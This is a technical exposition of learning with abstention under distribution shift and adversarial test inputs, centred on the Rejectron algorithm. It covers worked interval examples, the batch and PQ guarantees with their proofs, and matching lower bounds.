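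Their method uses P to measure how much the learner still has to find out about ordinary inputs. Let V be the set of rules that the learner has not yet ruled out, and let p_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh draws from P, with p₀(V) = 1. For some weight β, define

Θ(V) = p₀(V) + β·p₁(V) + … + βᵈ·p_d(V).

When an input x arrives, the learner splits V into the rules that label x as 0 and those that label it as 1, and computes Θ for each part. If both values exceed three quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label whose part has the larger value. If the prediction is wrong, only the part with the smaller value remains, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never drops below 1, the number of mistakes is at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

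The learner rarely abstains on clean inputs. If both parts of V shatter the same k points, then V shatters those points together with x. For a clean x, this happens with probability at most p_{k+1}(V), which has β times the weight of p_k(V) in Θ. The overlap between the two parts therefore averages at most Θ(V)/β. The learner abstains only if the overlap exceeds Θ(V)/2, which has probability at most 2/β by Markov's inequality. With β = T, the learner makes at most two false abstentions on average over the sequence. For d = 2 and a million rounds, it makes at most 96 mistakes.

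If the learner doesn't know P, the total number of mistakes and false abstentions can be much higher. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that for some class of VC dimension 1, this total is at least a constant times √T for every learner. In the proof, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and the target assigns 1 to the nodes on one path down from the root and 0 to all others. The proof divides the T rounds into √T blocks of equal length. Each block draws its inputs from about √T children of one node on the path, and only one of those children is also on the path.

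Until that child appears, any answer has roughly a 1/√T chance of being wrong, and in a constant fraction of the blocks it never appears. Only one block, chosen at random, is clean, and it looks just like the others, so each abstention also has about a 1/√T chance of being counted. Whether the learner answers or abstains, the expected number of errors plus counted abstentions over T rounds is therefore on the order of √T. A learner that knew P would recognize the clean block and could abstain in all the others without penalty.

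*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when P is unknown. The guarantee requires the adversary to fix its injections in advance, and the total error grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT) and proved that no learner can do better in general. The average error per round is then √(d/T), so reaching an average error of ε takes about d/ε² rounds, similar to the number of examples Rejectron needs. Such bounds exist only for particular classes, including linear classifiers, when the adversary reacts to the learner's decisions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the sequential model to noisy labels.

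How practical these models are depends mostly on whether labels are available. Yu and Blanchard showed that the learner doesn't need a label when it abstains, but it still needs one after each prediction. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and gets the answer when it evaluates the condition. Getting these labels may be impossible for messages on an online platform. Goldwasser and colleagues note that privacy rules may forbid anyone to label private messages, so the training data contains only public ones. The platform could still give a PQ-learner a batch of unlabeled messages, but it couldn't provide a correct label after every prediction.

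## The Rejectron algorithm, step by step

When all training labels are 0, an interval learner can count the test inputs in each gap between training inputs and reject the gaps that hold too many. Most classes have no such gaps, so Rejectron uses a more general test. It fits a classifier h to the training data, then searches the class C for another classifier that fits the same data but disagrees with h on many test inputs. The training data can't determine which is right, so Rejectron rejects every input on which the two differ and searches again.

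### The algorithm

Rejectron takes n labeled training inputs, n unlabeled test inputs, a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and a weight Λ, which is n + 1 unless the user changes it. In each round it scores the rules in C by how they differ from h. For a rule c, let a be the number of training inputs on which c and h differ. Let b be the number of test inputs on which they differ, counting only those that Rejectron still accepts. The score of c in round t is

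s_t(c) = (b − Λ·a)/n.

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Use the ERM to fit h to the labeled training data. Let S₁ contain every possible input.
2. In round t, find the rule c_t in C with the highest score.
3. If that score is at most ε, stop and return h together with S_t.
4. Otherwise, remove from S_t every input x for which c_t(x) ≠ h(x). Call the result S_{t+1} and return to step 2 for the next round.

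The classifier h never changes after step 1. Step 4 removes all inputs on which c_t and h differ, including those in neither sample, so the final S also applies to inputs that arrive later. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which extends the method to sequences of decisions, calls the rules c_t validators.

The adversary in the earlier example sends only numbers between 0.300 and 0.301, and h misclassifies all of them. The target fits all the training data and contradicts h on every test input, so the best score in round 1 is 1. Whichever interval Rejectron picks as c₁, it rejects the whole test batch, finds a best score of 0 in round 2, and stops. An interval that fits the training data can differ from h only in the two gaps beside the positive examples, so Rejectron rejects at most about 0.4% of P.

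### Why large errors cannot survive

The learner doesn't know f, but f belongs to C, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. Both h and f label every training input correctly, so a is zero for f. The score of f is therefore b/n, which equals err_x̃ because b counts the accepted test inputs on which h differs from f.

Rejectron stops only when the highest score is at most ε. At that point err_x̃ ≤ ε, because if h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would score above ε and the algorithm would continue. Rejectron doesn't have to pick f in any round, and it usually can't tell which candidate f is.

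This argument involves no probability. The bound on err_x̃ holds for every correctly labeled training set and every test batch, so it doesn't matter that a white-box adversary knows h. Only the bounds for new inputs are probabilistic, and they depend on how much data the learner has.

Rejecting inputs on which two rules disagree also works where a more obvious method fails. That method trains a classifier from C to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects those it classifies as test inputs. It fails on Kalai and Kanade's four-point example. Every line through the origin has u on one side and −u on the other, so no rule in C can separate both training points from v and −v.

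Rejectron can still reject v and −v. It compares h with a second line, turned far enough to change the labels of v and −v but not those of u and −u. The two lines give different labels in a pair of opposite wedges that contain v and −v. These two points make up about half of the test inputs, so the second line scores about one half. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the same point with a dense cluster of test inputs near ordinary negative examples. No line can separate the cluster from the training data, but another line that fits the training labels can label the whole cluster positive.

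### Why the weight is n + 1

A rule that differs from h on even one training input loses at least Λ/n from its score. It can gain at most 1, by differing from h on all n test inputs. With Λ = n + 1, its score is at most 1 − (n + 1)/n = −1/n. Since h always scores 0, Rejectron never chooses such a rule. The weight n + 1 is the smallest whole number that makes all these scores negative.

Every c_t therefore agrees with h on all the training inputs, so S contains all of them when the algorithm stops. This keeps rejections on P low. The training inputs are a random sample from P, so a set that contains all of them probably contains nearly all of P, if it isn't too complicated.

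Goldwasser and colleagues note that the guarantees also hold when an adversary adds correctly labeled examples to the training set. These examples can rule out other candidates but not f. The weight Λ must then exceed the total number of training examples, including the added ones. With 1,000 genuine examples and 500 added ones, for instance, Λ should be at least 1,501.

### Finding c_t with one call to the ERM

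An ERM minimizes errors on labeled data, whereas step 2 asks for a rule that contradicts h on unlabeled inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues turn the second task into the first by building an artificial data set in each round:

- Λ copies of each training input, with the label that h gives it
- one copy of each test input that Rejectron still accepts, with the opposite of the label that h gives it

A rule c makes Λ errors for each training input on which it differs from h. On the test inputs it makes an error wherever it *agrees* with h. If m of the test inputs are still accepted, the total is

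Λ·a + (m − b) = m − n·s_t(c).

Neither m nor n depends on c, so the rule with the fewest errors on the artificial data set also has the highest score. One ERM call finds this rule, using at most (Λ + 1)n examples, or (n + 2)n with the default weight.

For intervals, the ERM is simple to write. If h labels everything 0, the ERM sorts the inputs, gives each accepted test input a value of +1 and each training input −Λ, and finds the consecutive stretch with the largest total in a single pass through the sorted list. For many other classes, no one knows a fast method.

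### The number of rounds

Each round that ends in a rejection removes more than εn test inputs from S. The score of c_t is above ε, and the penalty for training disagreements can only lower it, so b/n must also be above ε. The round removes all b test inputs in S on which c_t and h differ.

Each of the n test inputs can leave S at most once. If T rounds reject inputs, they remove more than Tεn in total, so Tεn < n and T < 1/ε. With ε = 2%, at most 49 rounds reject inputs. Including the first fit and the final round, Rejectron calls the ERM at most 51 times.

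The limit also keeps S simple. The input space may be infinite, so Rejectron can't store S as a list of inputs. It stores the classifiers h, c₁, …, c_T instead and accepts an input x exactly when

h(x) = c₁(x) = … = c_T(x).

While it runs, Rejectron also keeps a list of the test inputs still in S. Updating this list takes at most n evaluations of the newest classifier per round. After the run, checking a new input takes at most 50 evaluations if ε = 2%.

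### A run by hand

Let the possible inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and let C contain every interval of them, including the empty one, which labels everything 0. The training inputs are 2, 4, 6, 8, 14, 16, 18 and 20, all labeled 0. The test inputs are 4, 5, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 16. Both samples have n = 8, so Λ = 9, and the tolerance is ε = 0.25.

Several intervals fit the training data. Suppose the ERM returns the empty one, so h labels everything 0. A candidate interval then differs from h on exactly the numbers it contains. The table gives the scores of some candidates in round 1 and their errors on the artificial data set, which has 9 × 8 + 8 = 80 examples.

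| Candidate | Test inputs inside (b) | Training inputs inside (a) | Score | Errors on the artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 alone | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 7 |
| 10 to 11 | 4 | 0 | 4/8 | 4 |
| 10 to 12 | 5 | 0 | 5/8 | 3 |
| 8 to 12 | 5 | 1 | −4/8 | 12 |
| 5 to 12 | 6 | 2 | −12/8 | 20 |
| 4 to 16 | 8 | 5 | −37/8 | 45 |

The interval from 10 to 12 has the highest score. Extending it down to 5 would add one more test input, but it would also take in the training inputs 6 and 8, at a cost of 18/8. The best score, 5/8, is above 0.25, so Rejectron rejects 10, 11 and 12. (The intervals from 9 to 12, 10 to 13 and 9 to 13 score the same, and an ERM that preferred one of them would lead Rejectron to reject 9, 13 or both as well.)

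In round 2, only the test inputs 4, 5 and 16 remain. An interval that contains 4 or 16 incurs the penalty for a training input, so the best candidate is the interval containing only 5. Its score of 1/8 is below 0.25, so Rejectron stops. It returns two classifiers, the empty interval and the interval from 10 to 12. They disagree on a later input of 11, so the learner rejects it. Both label 17 as 0, so the learner outputs 0.

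The learner still doesn't know whether 5 is positive. If f is the interval that contains only 5, the learner misclassifies one of the eight test inputs, which is within the allowed 25%. If f is any other interval that fits the training data, the learner makes no errors on the batch.

The result also depends on which h the ERM returns. Suppose it returns the interval from 10 to 12, which fits the training data just as well. The best candidate in round 1 is then the interval containing only 5. It disagrees with h on 5, where h predicts 0, and on the five test inputs from 10 to 12, where h predicts 1, so it scores 6/8. Rejectron rejects 5, 10, 11 and 12. Only 4 and 16 remain, so the best score in round 2 is 0. This run rejects one more number than the first, but both runs satisfy the error bound.

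When h is the empty interval, Rejectron behaves much like the gap-counting rule with k = εn, which is 2 here. Only the gap from 9 to 13 holds more than two test inputs. The gap-counting rule rejects all of that gap, while Rejectron may reject only the part that contains test inputs.

### Rejecting every disagreement

Rivest and Sloan's zero-error standard requires a stricter rule, which rejects any input on which two classifiers that fit the training data disagree. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this the consistent selective strategy and prove that no other rule guaranteed to make no errors can accept more inputs.

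In the example, the strict rule rejects all 12 numbers that are missing from the training sample. It rejects each one because the empty interval and the interval containing only that number both fit the training data but label the number differently. The rule therefore answers on two of the eight test inputs, 4 and 16, whose labels the learner has already seen. Rejectron's first run rejects three of the 12 missing numbers and accepts the other nine.

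Rejectron never rejects anything that the strict rule accepts, since h and every c_t fit the training data. It accepts more because the tolerance ε lets it ignore disagreements that affect few test inputs, such as the one about 5, and because it ignores disagreements about numbers that don't occur in the test batch.

Lowering ε removes only the first difference. With ε = 0.1, the score of 1/8 in round 2 is high enough for Rejectron to reject 5, and it stops in round 3, where the best score is 0. It then accepts the same two test inputs as the strict rule and can't make errors on the batch. But it still accepts 1, 3, 7, 9, 13, 15, 17 and 19, because no test input falls on them.

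How much the strict rule rejects depends heavily on the class. For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejected share of P is at most

(N·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n,

where N is the number of rules in C or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. For intervals of the numbers from 1 to 20, N is 20. With 1,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the strict rule rejects at most 1.7% of P. With a million possible inputs instead of 20, the bound says nothing until n is above about 693,000. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some classes this dependence on N is unavoidable, apart from constant factors.

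For infinite classes, the strict rule can fail completely, even when the VC dimension is small. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with two arcs in the plane that curve toward each other. P is uniform over the arcs, and a line between them separates the positive inputs from the negative ones. The lines that fit the training data all agree that an input is positive only inside the polygon whose corners are the positive training inputs. The polygon meets the positive arc only at those corners, and the same is true on the negative side. A new input from P lands on a corner with probability zero, so the strict rule rejects all new inputs, however many training examples there are.

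A line that fits the training data can mislabel only stretches of the arcs that contain no training inputs. When the test inputs also come from P and there is enough data, these stretches are so short that they contain fewer than εn test inputs in total, so Rejectron stops in round 1 without rejecting anything.

The strict rule is easier to compute. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener decide whether to reject an input by adding it to the training set, first with one label and then with the other. If a line can separate the positive examples from the negative ones in both cases, they reject the input. Each check is easy because it only involves finding out whether a perfect fit exists. Rejectron has the harder task of finding how many test inputs a classifier can label differently at once while still fitting the training data.

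### Where Rejectron breaks

Usually no rule fits the artificial data set perfectly. In the example, the input 4 appears nine times with the label 0 and once with the label 1, so every rule gets at least one copy wrong. The ERM therefore has to find the rule with the fewest errors, as if the labels were noisy, even though the original labels contain no errors. Doing this exactly is NP-hard for some very simple classes, and Klivans and colleagues point out that Rejectron requires it even when P is a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian.

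An approximate ERM can make Rejectron stop too soon. Suppose in round 1 of the example the ERM misses the interval from 10 to 12 and returns 5 alone, with a score of 1/8. Rejectron then stops and accepts everything. If f is the interval from 10 to 12, h is wrong on five of the eight test inputs, and the output doesn't show this. An approximate ERM can't make Rejectron reject inputs based on a rule that differs from h on a training input, because Rejectron computes the score of every rule it receives, and such a rule always has a negative score.

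If the ERM's rule can score up to α below the best one, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + α. Keeping α small is a strict requirement because the artificial data set is so large. With n = 1,000, it has up to 1,002,000 examples, and keeping α to 1% means making at most ten unnecessary errors. An ERM that came within one percentage point of the best error rate on this data could make about 10,000 unnecessary errors, ten times the number of test inputs, which would make the guarantee worthless.

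The size of the data set is also a problem. With a million inputs in each sample, it contains about a trillion examples, nearly all of them copies. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses weights instead of copies. Each training input counts once and each test input counts 1/(n + 1), so contradicting h on the whole test batch counts for less than agreeing with it on one training input. This gives the same choice of rule with only 2n examples, but the learning procedure has to accept weights and needs just as much precision as before.

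Ginsberg and colleagues list two other practical obstacles. Rejectron handles only two classes, because with three or more there is no single opposite label to give a test input. More seriously, in their view, it has no way to control overfitting. If C contained every possible rule, one of them would fit the training data and contradict h on every test input not in that data. Rejectron would then reject all those inputs in round 1, even if Q were the same as P. A small VC dimension prevents this when there is enough data, but a flexible model such as a large neural network may come close to this failure.

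A single wrong training label can also make the algorithm fail. Suppose f is the interval from 10 to 12, but the training input 4 is labeled 1 by mistake. The ERM might return the interval that contains only 4. To agree with this h on the training inputs, an interval must contain 4 but not 2 or 6, so it can disagree with h on only one test input, 5. The best score is 1/8, so Rejectron stops in round 1 and accepts every test input. It is then wrong on 4 and on all five test inputs from 10 to 12, which makes six errors on eight test inputs.

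The target f differs from h on those six test inputs but also on the training input 4, so its score is (6 − 9)/8. With Λ = 2, its score would be (6 − 2)/8, or one half, and Rejectron would not stop in round 1. A smaller weight can therefore help when labels are noisy, but it also allows Rejectron to reject some of the training inputs.

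## How much data is needed: the upper and lower bounds

The gap-counting rule for intervals shows how abstention affects the amount of data a learner needs. With n training inputs, n test inputs and a limit of k test inputs per gap, the rule misclassifies at most a fraction k/n of the test batch and rejects at most about 2/k of P on average. Increasing k lowers the bound on rejections but raises the bound on errors. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at k = √(2n), where each equals √(2/n). With a million inputs of each kind, both bounds are about 0.14%. Ordinary learning with P = Q would have an error rate of around d/n, which is 0.0002% for intervals (d = 2).

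Rejectron has a similar guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d, with √(d/n) in place of √(2/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for both of their models and also proved that for some classes no learner can do better.

### The two guarantees

The batch theorem concerns the white-box adversary, who replaces inputs in a true test batch z to make an altered batch x̃. Let

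ε* = √((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ),

and run Rejectron with tolerance ε*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs and z, every batch x̃ that the adversary could submit satisfies

err_x̃ ≤ ε* and rej_z ≤ ε*.

The PQ theorem concerns future inputs from P and Q. It has the same form but larger constants:

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron then achieves

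err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*.

The table gives the values of these bounds for d = 10 and δ = 5%.

| Inputs of each kind (n) | err_x̃ and rej_z, each at most | err_Q at most | rej_P at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.9% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 million | 2.0% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 10 million | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

A hundred times as much data improves the guarantees by a factor of about 8.5, rather than 10, because the logarithm grows with n. For n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1%, but the constant and the logarithm together multiply it by almost ten.

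The theorem bounds the sum rej_P + err_Q by 3ε*. With d = 10 and δ = 5%, Rejectron needs about 4.6 million labeled inputs from P and as many unlabeled inputs from Q to bring this bound down to 5%.

The theorem covers the worst case, and many problems are much easier. For intervals with 1,000 training examples, it guarantees only that err_Q is at most 79% and rej_P at most 39%, but the learner that abstains only in the two gaps makes no errors and rejects about 0.4% of P.

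### Why the batch guarantee holds

We already know that when Rejectron stops in the realizable setting, err_x̃ is at most ε with certainty, and S contains all n training inputs. We still have to prove that S also contains nearly all of z.

This would be easy if S were fixed in advance. A set that leaves out 1% of P contains all of 1,000 random training inputs with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But S depends on the training inputs and on the batch chosen by the adversary, who has seen z. The adversary could look for a batch that makes Rejectron return a set that contains all the training inputs but leaves out many inputs in z. The proof therefore has to cover every set that Rejectron could return.

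We can draw 2n inputs from P, shuffle them, and use the first n as training inputs and the rest as z. This produces the same distribution as drawing the two samples separately. A fixed possible set S that leaves out s of the 2n inputs can contain every training input only if all s omitted inputs land in z. The first lands there with probability 1/2, the next then does with probability (n − 1)/(2n − 1), and so on. None of these factors exceeds 1/2, so their product is at most 2⁻ˢ. With n = 8 and s = 3, for example, the product is (8·7·6)/(16·15·14), which is 10%, and the bound is 12.5%.

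If S rejects a fraction q of z and no training inputs, then s = qn. The probability of this outcome for a fixed S is therefore at most 2^(−qn).

To count the possible sets S, we only need to consider their effect on the 2n inputs, even though there may be infinitely many sets. This effect depends on how the classifiers h, c₁, …, c_T label those inputs, and Sauer's lemma limits the number of labelings.

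For any m inputs, let F be the set of distinct labelings that the class C gives them. The lemma follows from the fact that F shatters at least as many subsets of the m inputs as it has members. The proof of this fact is by induction on the size of F. A single labeling shatters the empty subset, so the fact holds when F has one member. If F has more, its labelings differ on some input x. Split F into the labelings that give x a 0 and those that give it a 1, and assume that the fact holds for each part. Neither part shatters a subset that contains x, because x has only one label within each part. If only one part shatters a subset, F shatters that subset too. If both parts do, F shatters it both with and without x. So F shatters at least as many subsets as the two parts have labelings in total.

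Since C shatters no subset with more than d members, the number of labelings is at most the number of subsets with d members or fewer. For intervals and 20 numbers, this bound is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. In general, the bound is at most mᵈ when d is at least 2, and m + 1 when d = 1.

Each classifier can therefore label the 2n inputs in at most (2n)ᵈ ways (ignoring the extra 1 when d = 1). Rejectron outputs T + 1 classifiers, so it can produce at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) rejection patterns. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and T = 16, this is about 2²⁹⁹⁴. The 200,000 inputs have 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so only a tiny share of them can be the set that Rejectron rejects.

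**Putting the two together.** The probability that any of these patterns accepts all the training inputs and rejects more than a fraction q of z is at most

(2n)^(d(T+1)) · 2^(−qn).

This equals δ when q = (1/n)·(d(T+1)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)). The number of rounds T is below 1/ε, so T + 1 is at most 2/ε. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rej_z ≤ (1/n)·((2d/ε)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)),

whatever batch the adversary submits. Setting ε = ε* makes the right-hand side at most ε*, which completes the proof.

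Replacing T + 1 by 2/ε simplifies the formula but roughly doubles the bound. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the tolerance is 5.9%, so at most 16 rounds can reject inputs. Using T = 16 directly gives a bound of 3.0% on rej_z instead of 5.9%.

The bounds also hold if an adversary adds correctly labeled training examples, provided that Λ is large enough and n is still the number of genuine examples. The proof still works because the genuine training inputs remain a random half of the 2n draws, and the count already includes every classifier that the added examples could lead Rejectron to choose.

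### Trading errors for rejections

The tolerance ε limits errors directly, but it also affects rejections. A smaller ε allows more rounds, and each round adds a classifier to the definition of S. With more classifiers, S can fit more closely around the training inputs and leave out more of P. The table shows this effect in the batch model for d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%.

| Tolerance ε, which bounds err_x̃ | Maximum rounds with rejections | Bound on rej_z |
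|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 35.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 17.6% |
| 5.9% | 16 | 5.9% |
| 20% | 4 | 1.8% |

The product of the two bounds is always (2d/n)·log₂(2n), or about 0.35% here. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, an error rate of ε comes with a rejection rate of d/(nε). The two rates are equal when ε² = d/n, which gives the rate √(d/n).

A user who considers an error ten times as bad as a false rejection would minimize ten times the error bound plus the rejection bound, rather than making the two bounds equal. In this example, the best tolerance is about 1.9%, which gives a rejection bound of about 18.8%.

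Other methods have a similar trade-off. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* uses polynomial regression instead of an ERM. If its selector rejects at most about a fraction ρ of P, the error on the selected part of Q is at most about (λ + e)/ρ, where e is the classifier's training error and λ measures how badly the best single rule does on both distributions. In the realizable setting λ is zero, so the bound is about e/ρ, and halving ρ doubles it. When λ is positive, Klivans and colleagues note that no amount of data can bring the error below the order of λ/ρ.

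### From the batch to future inputs

The PQ theorem needs two more steps, because a good result on the given samples might not extend to new inputs.

For rejections, suppose that some S contains all n training inputs but rejects more than a fraction ξ of P. Imagine drawing a second sample of n inputs from P. With probability at least one half, S rejects at least ξn/2 of them. The random-split argument applies to this imaginary batch, and the probability that such an S exists is at most

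2·(2n)^(d(T+1)) · 2^(−ξn/2).

Goldwasser and colleagues take this inequality from a 1989 theorem by Anselm Blumer and three co-authors. It roughly doubles the bound on rejections.

For errors, the learner knows only that it misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the test batch. Its error rate on Q could be higher, because Rejectron chose S using that very batch. Once h is fixed, the inputs that are both accepted and misclassified depend only on c₁ to c_T, which can label 2n inputs in at most (2n)^(dT) ways. The probability that any choice of these classifiers has an error rate of at most ε on the batch but more than 2ε on Q is at most

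8·(2n)^(d/ε) · e^(−εn/8).

This is small only if εn/8 exceeds (d/ε)·ln(2n), so ε must be larger than √(8d·ln(2n)/n). For smaller ε, S is so flexible that a low error rate on the batch is weak evidence about future inputs.

As a result, a user can accept a higher error bound on future inputs in exchange for a lower rejection bound, but not the reverse. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, raising ε from 10% to 20% lowers the bound on rej_P to 3.5% and raises the bound on err_Q to 40%. But lowering ε to 2% would raise the bound on rej_P without improving the bound on err_Q. The batch model has no such limit, because its error bound applies only to inputs that Rejectron has already examined.

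The PQ analysis could also cover an adversary who chooses Q after seeing h, because neither half of the proof requires Q to be independent of the training sample. The error bound holds for each fixed training set, with randomness only in the draw of test inputs, and the rejection bound holds for all test batches at once. The test inputs must still be independent draws from the Q the adversary chooses.

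### When the square root does not matter

Rejectron's guarantee is of order √(d/n) even when P and Q are equal. Kalai and Kanade (2021) criticize this in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, since ordinary learning achieves d/n. But when P and Q are equal, the algorithm does better than its guarantee.

Consider all pairs of classifiers in C that fit the training data. Two classifiers can label 2n inputs in at most (2n)^(2d) ways. By the random-split argument, with probability at least 1 − δ, no such pair disagrees on more than

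(1/n)·(2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))

of a new batch from P. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, this is 0.36%. Rejectron's tolerance is 5.9%, so no candidate scores high enough in round 1. Rejectron stops without rejecting anything. Because f is one of the classifiers that fit the training data, h misclassifies at most 0.36% of the batch. This is the ordinary d/n rate, up to the logarithm.

Similar reasoning applies if Q(x) ≤ M·P(x) for every x. Disagreements are then at most M times as common under Q as under P, so they make up at most order M·d/n of Q. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is below a tolerance of order √(d/n) as long as M is well below √(n/d). The √(d/n) rate matters when Q is more heavily concentrated on a small part of P than this bound on M allows, or lies partly outside P's support.

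### Why no learner can avoid it in general

Goldwasser and colleagues proved their lower bound with a class C whose rules each label exactly d whole numbers 1 and all others 0. Its VC dimension is d. For a given n, set k = √(8dn) and choose the distributions as follows:

- P is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 8n.
- Q is uniform over the numbers from 1 to k.
- The target f labels d randomly chosen numbers between 1 and k as 1.

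With n = 5,000 and d = 1, P covers 40,000 numbers and Q covers the first 200, one of which has the label 1.

The training sample contains each number with probability at most 1/8, so on average the learner has seen at most 1/8 of Q's k numbers and at most 1/8 of the d hidden ones. The sum of these two fractions is at most 1/4 on average, so by Markov's inequality it is at most 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. When this happens, at least half of Q's numbers and at least half of the hidden ones are missing from the training sample.

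The learner can't tell the missing numbers apart, so it has nothing to gain by treating them differently. It has three options:

- **Reject them.** There are at least k/2 of them, each with probability 1/(8n) under P. So rej_P is at least k/(16n). In the example, this is 100/40,000, or 0.25%.
- **Predict 0.** At least d/2 of them have the label 1, each with probability 1/k under Q. So err_Q is at least d/(2k), which is 0.25% in the example. (The actual error is 0.5%, because half of one hidden number can't be missing.)
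- **Predict 1.** At least k/2 − d of them have the label 0. So err_Q is at least 1/2 − d/k, which is 49.5% in the example.

With k = √(8dn), the first two losses both equal √(d/(32n)), and predicting 1 gives at least as large a loss whenever n ≥ 2d. This situation arises at least half the time, so the expected value of rej_P + err_Q is at least ½·√(d/(32n)). This is an average over the possible targets, so for every learner there is some target f for which the expected value is at least this large.

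The value of k is chosen so that the two reasonable options have equal loss. If Q covered only 20 numbers, the learner could reject them all with a loss of 0.05%. If Q covered 4,000, predicting 0 on all of them would give a loss of only 0.025%. At k = 200, Q is 200 times as concentrated as P on the numbers it covers. In general, this ratio is √(8n/d), which is of the same order as the value of M at which the square root starts to matter.

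The upper and lower bounds depend on d and n in the same way, apart from the logarithm, but their constants differ greatly. In the example, the lower-bound proof shows only that the error and rejection rates add up to at least 0.125% on average. A direct calculation gives a sum of about 0.39% for the best possible learner, which rejects the missing numbers unless it has already seen the hidden one. The PQ theorem with d = 1, n = 5,000 and δ = 5% allows a sum of up to 39%. Since the bound depends on the square root of n, tightening the guarantee by a factor of 100 would take roughly 10,000 times as much data.

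Both distributions are fixed before the learner sees any data, so the same bound would hold for a learner that knew P and Q exactly. Such a learner could generate as many unlabeled test inputs as it liked, so more of them can't help. Only more labeled inputs from P would help, and reaching a sum of ε takes at least on the order of d/ε² of them.

The difficulty comes from counting errors under Q and rejections under P. Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by ignoring rejections on P and adding a loss of α for each rejected test input. They bound the average loss by α·|P − Q| plus a term of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, |P − Q| is 99.5%, so the learner could reject nearly every test input and still meet the bound. The improvement is useful when P and Q overlap more. It also applies only to the average loss, since they show that a bound that holds with high probability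 must allow a loss of order α/√n.

### Small batches and the white-box adversary

The white-box adversary can also exploit a small test batch. Suppose the batch has m inputs and the training set has n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some class of VC dimension d, the expected value of rej_z + err_x̃ is at least a constant times

√(d/min(m, n))

for every learner, provided that m and n are both at least 4d. When n is the smaller number, the adversary can ignore z and draw its batch from the Q in the previous construction. The case of a small batch needs a new strategy, which uses the adversary's knowledge of z.

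Take n = 5,000, m = 400 and d = 1. P is again uniform over the numbers from 1 to 40,000, but now the single number with the label 1 can be any of them. It is missing from the training sample about 88% of the time. When it is, the adversary does the following:

1. It picks 20 different numbers from z that have the label 0 and are missing from the training sample.
2. It adds the hidden number with the label 1, which makes 21 numbers.
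3. It repeats each of them 19 times, which fills 399 of the 400 places in the batch.
4. It fills the last place with 40,001, which P never produces.

The learner sees 21 unfamiliar numbers, each repeated equally often. If it rejects them all, it rejects at least 20 of the 400 inputs in the original batch, so rej_z is at least 5%. If it predicts 0 on all of them, it makes 19 errors, an error rate of 4.75%. If it predicts 1 on all of them, it makes 380 errors, an error rate of 95%. The average loss is therefore about 4%, including cases where the hidden number is in the training sample.

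More training data doesn't solve the problem. With a million training examples, the adversary can get the same result by following the same steps with a P that covers eight million numbers. For the general bound, the adversary uses about √(md) genuine numbers and d/2 hidden ones. Reaching a sum of ε against this adversary therefore requires on the order of d/ε² training inputs and as many test inputs. Rejectron needs this many of each, up to a logarithmic factor.

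This strategy works because the batch model counts rejections in z, where each input makes up 1/m of the total. In the PQ model, rejecting the same 21 numbers would mean rejecting only 21/40,000 of P, or about 0.05%.

### Which classes are this hard

The lower bounds show only that *some* class of each VC dimension is this hard. Cutoff rules have a VC dimension of 1, but a learner can avoid all errors on them while rejecting about 2/n of P, even without test inputs.

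Something similar holds for every class with a finite star number s. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) uses a result by Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang that every training sample has a subset of at most s examples that rules out exactly the same rules in C as the whole sample. If n + 1 inputs are drawn from P and the last is treated as new, the other n determine its label unless it is in the subset selected from all n + 1. Since the inputs are in random order, the last one is in that subset with probability at most s/(n + 1). A learner that rejects every input on which two rules in C that fit the training sample disagree therefore makes no errors and rejects at most s/(n + 1) of P on average. For cutoffs, s is 2.

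The lower bound for d = 1 also holds whenever the star number is infinite. For any n, take h₀ and inputs x₁ to x_{8n} as in the definition of the star number. Let P be uniform over these inputs and Q uniform over the first √(8n), and choose the target at random among the rules that differ from h₀ on one of Q's inputs. The learner has the same three options, with h₀'s label in place of 0, and its expected cost is at least √(1/(128n)).

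So for a class of finite VC dimension, the worst-case sum of errors and rejections can fall as fast as 1/n if the star number is finite, but no faster than 1/√n if it's infinite. Intervals and halfspaces have infinite star numbers, so the slower limit applies to them.

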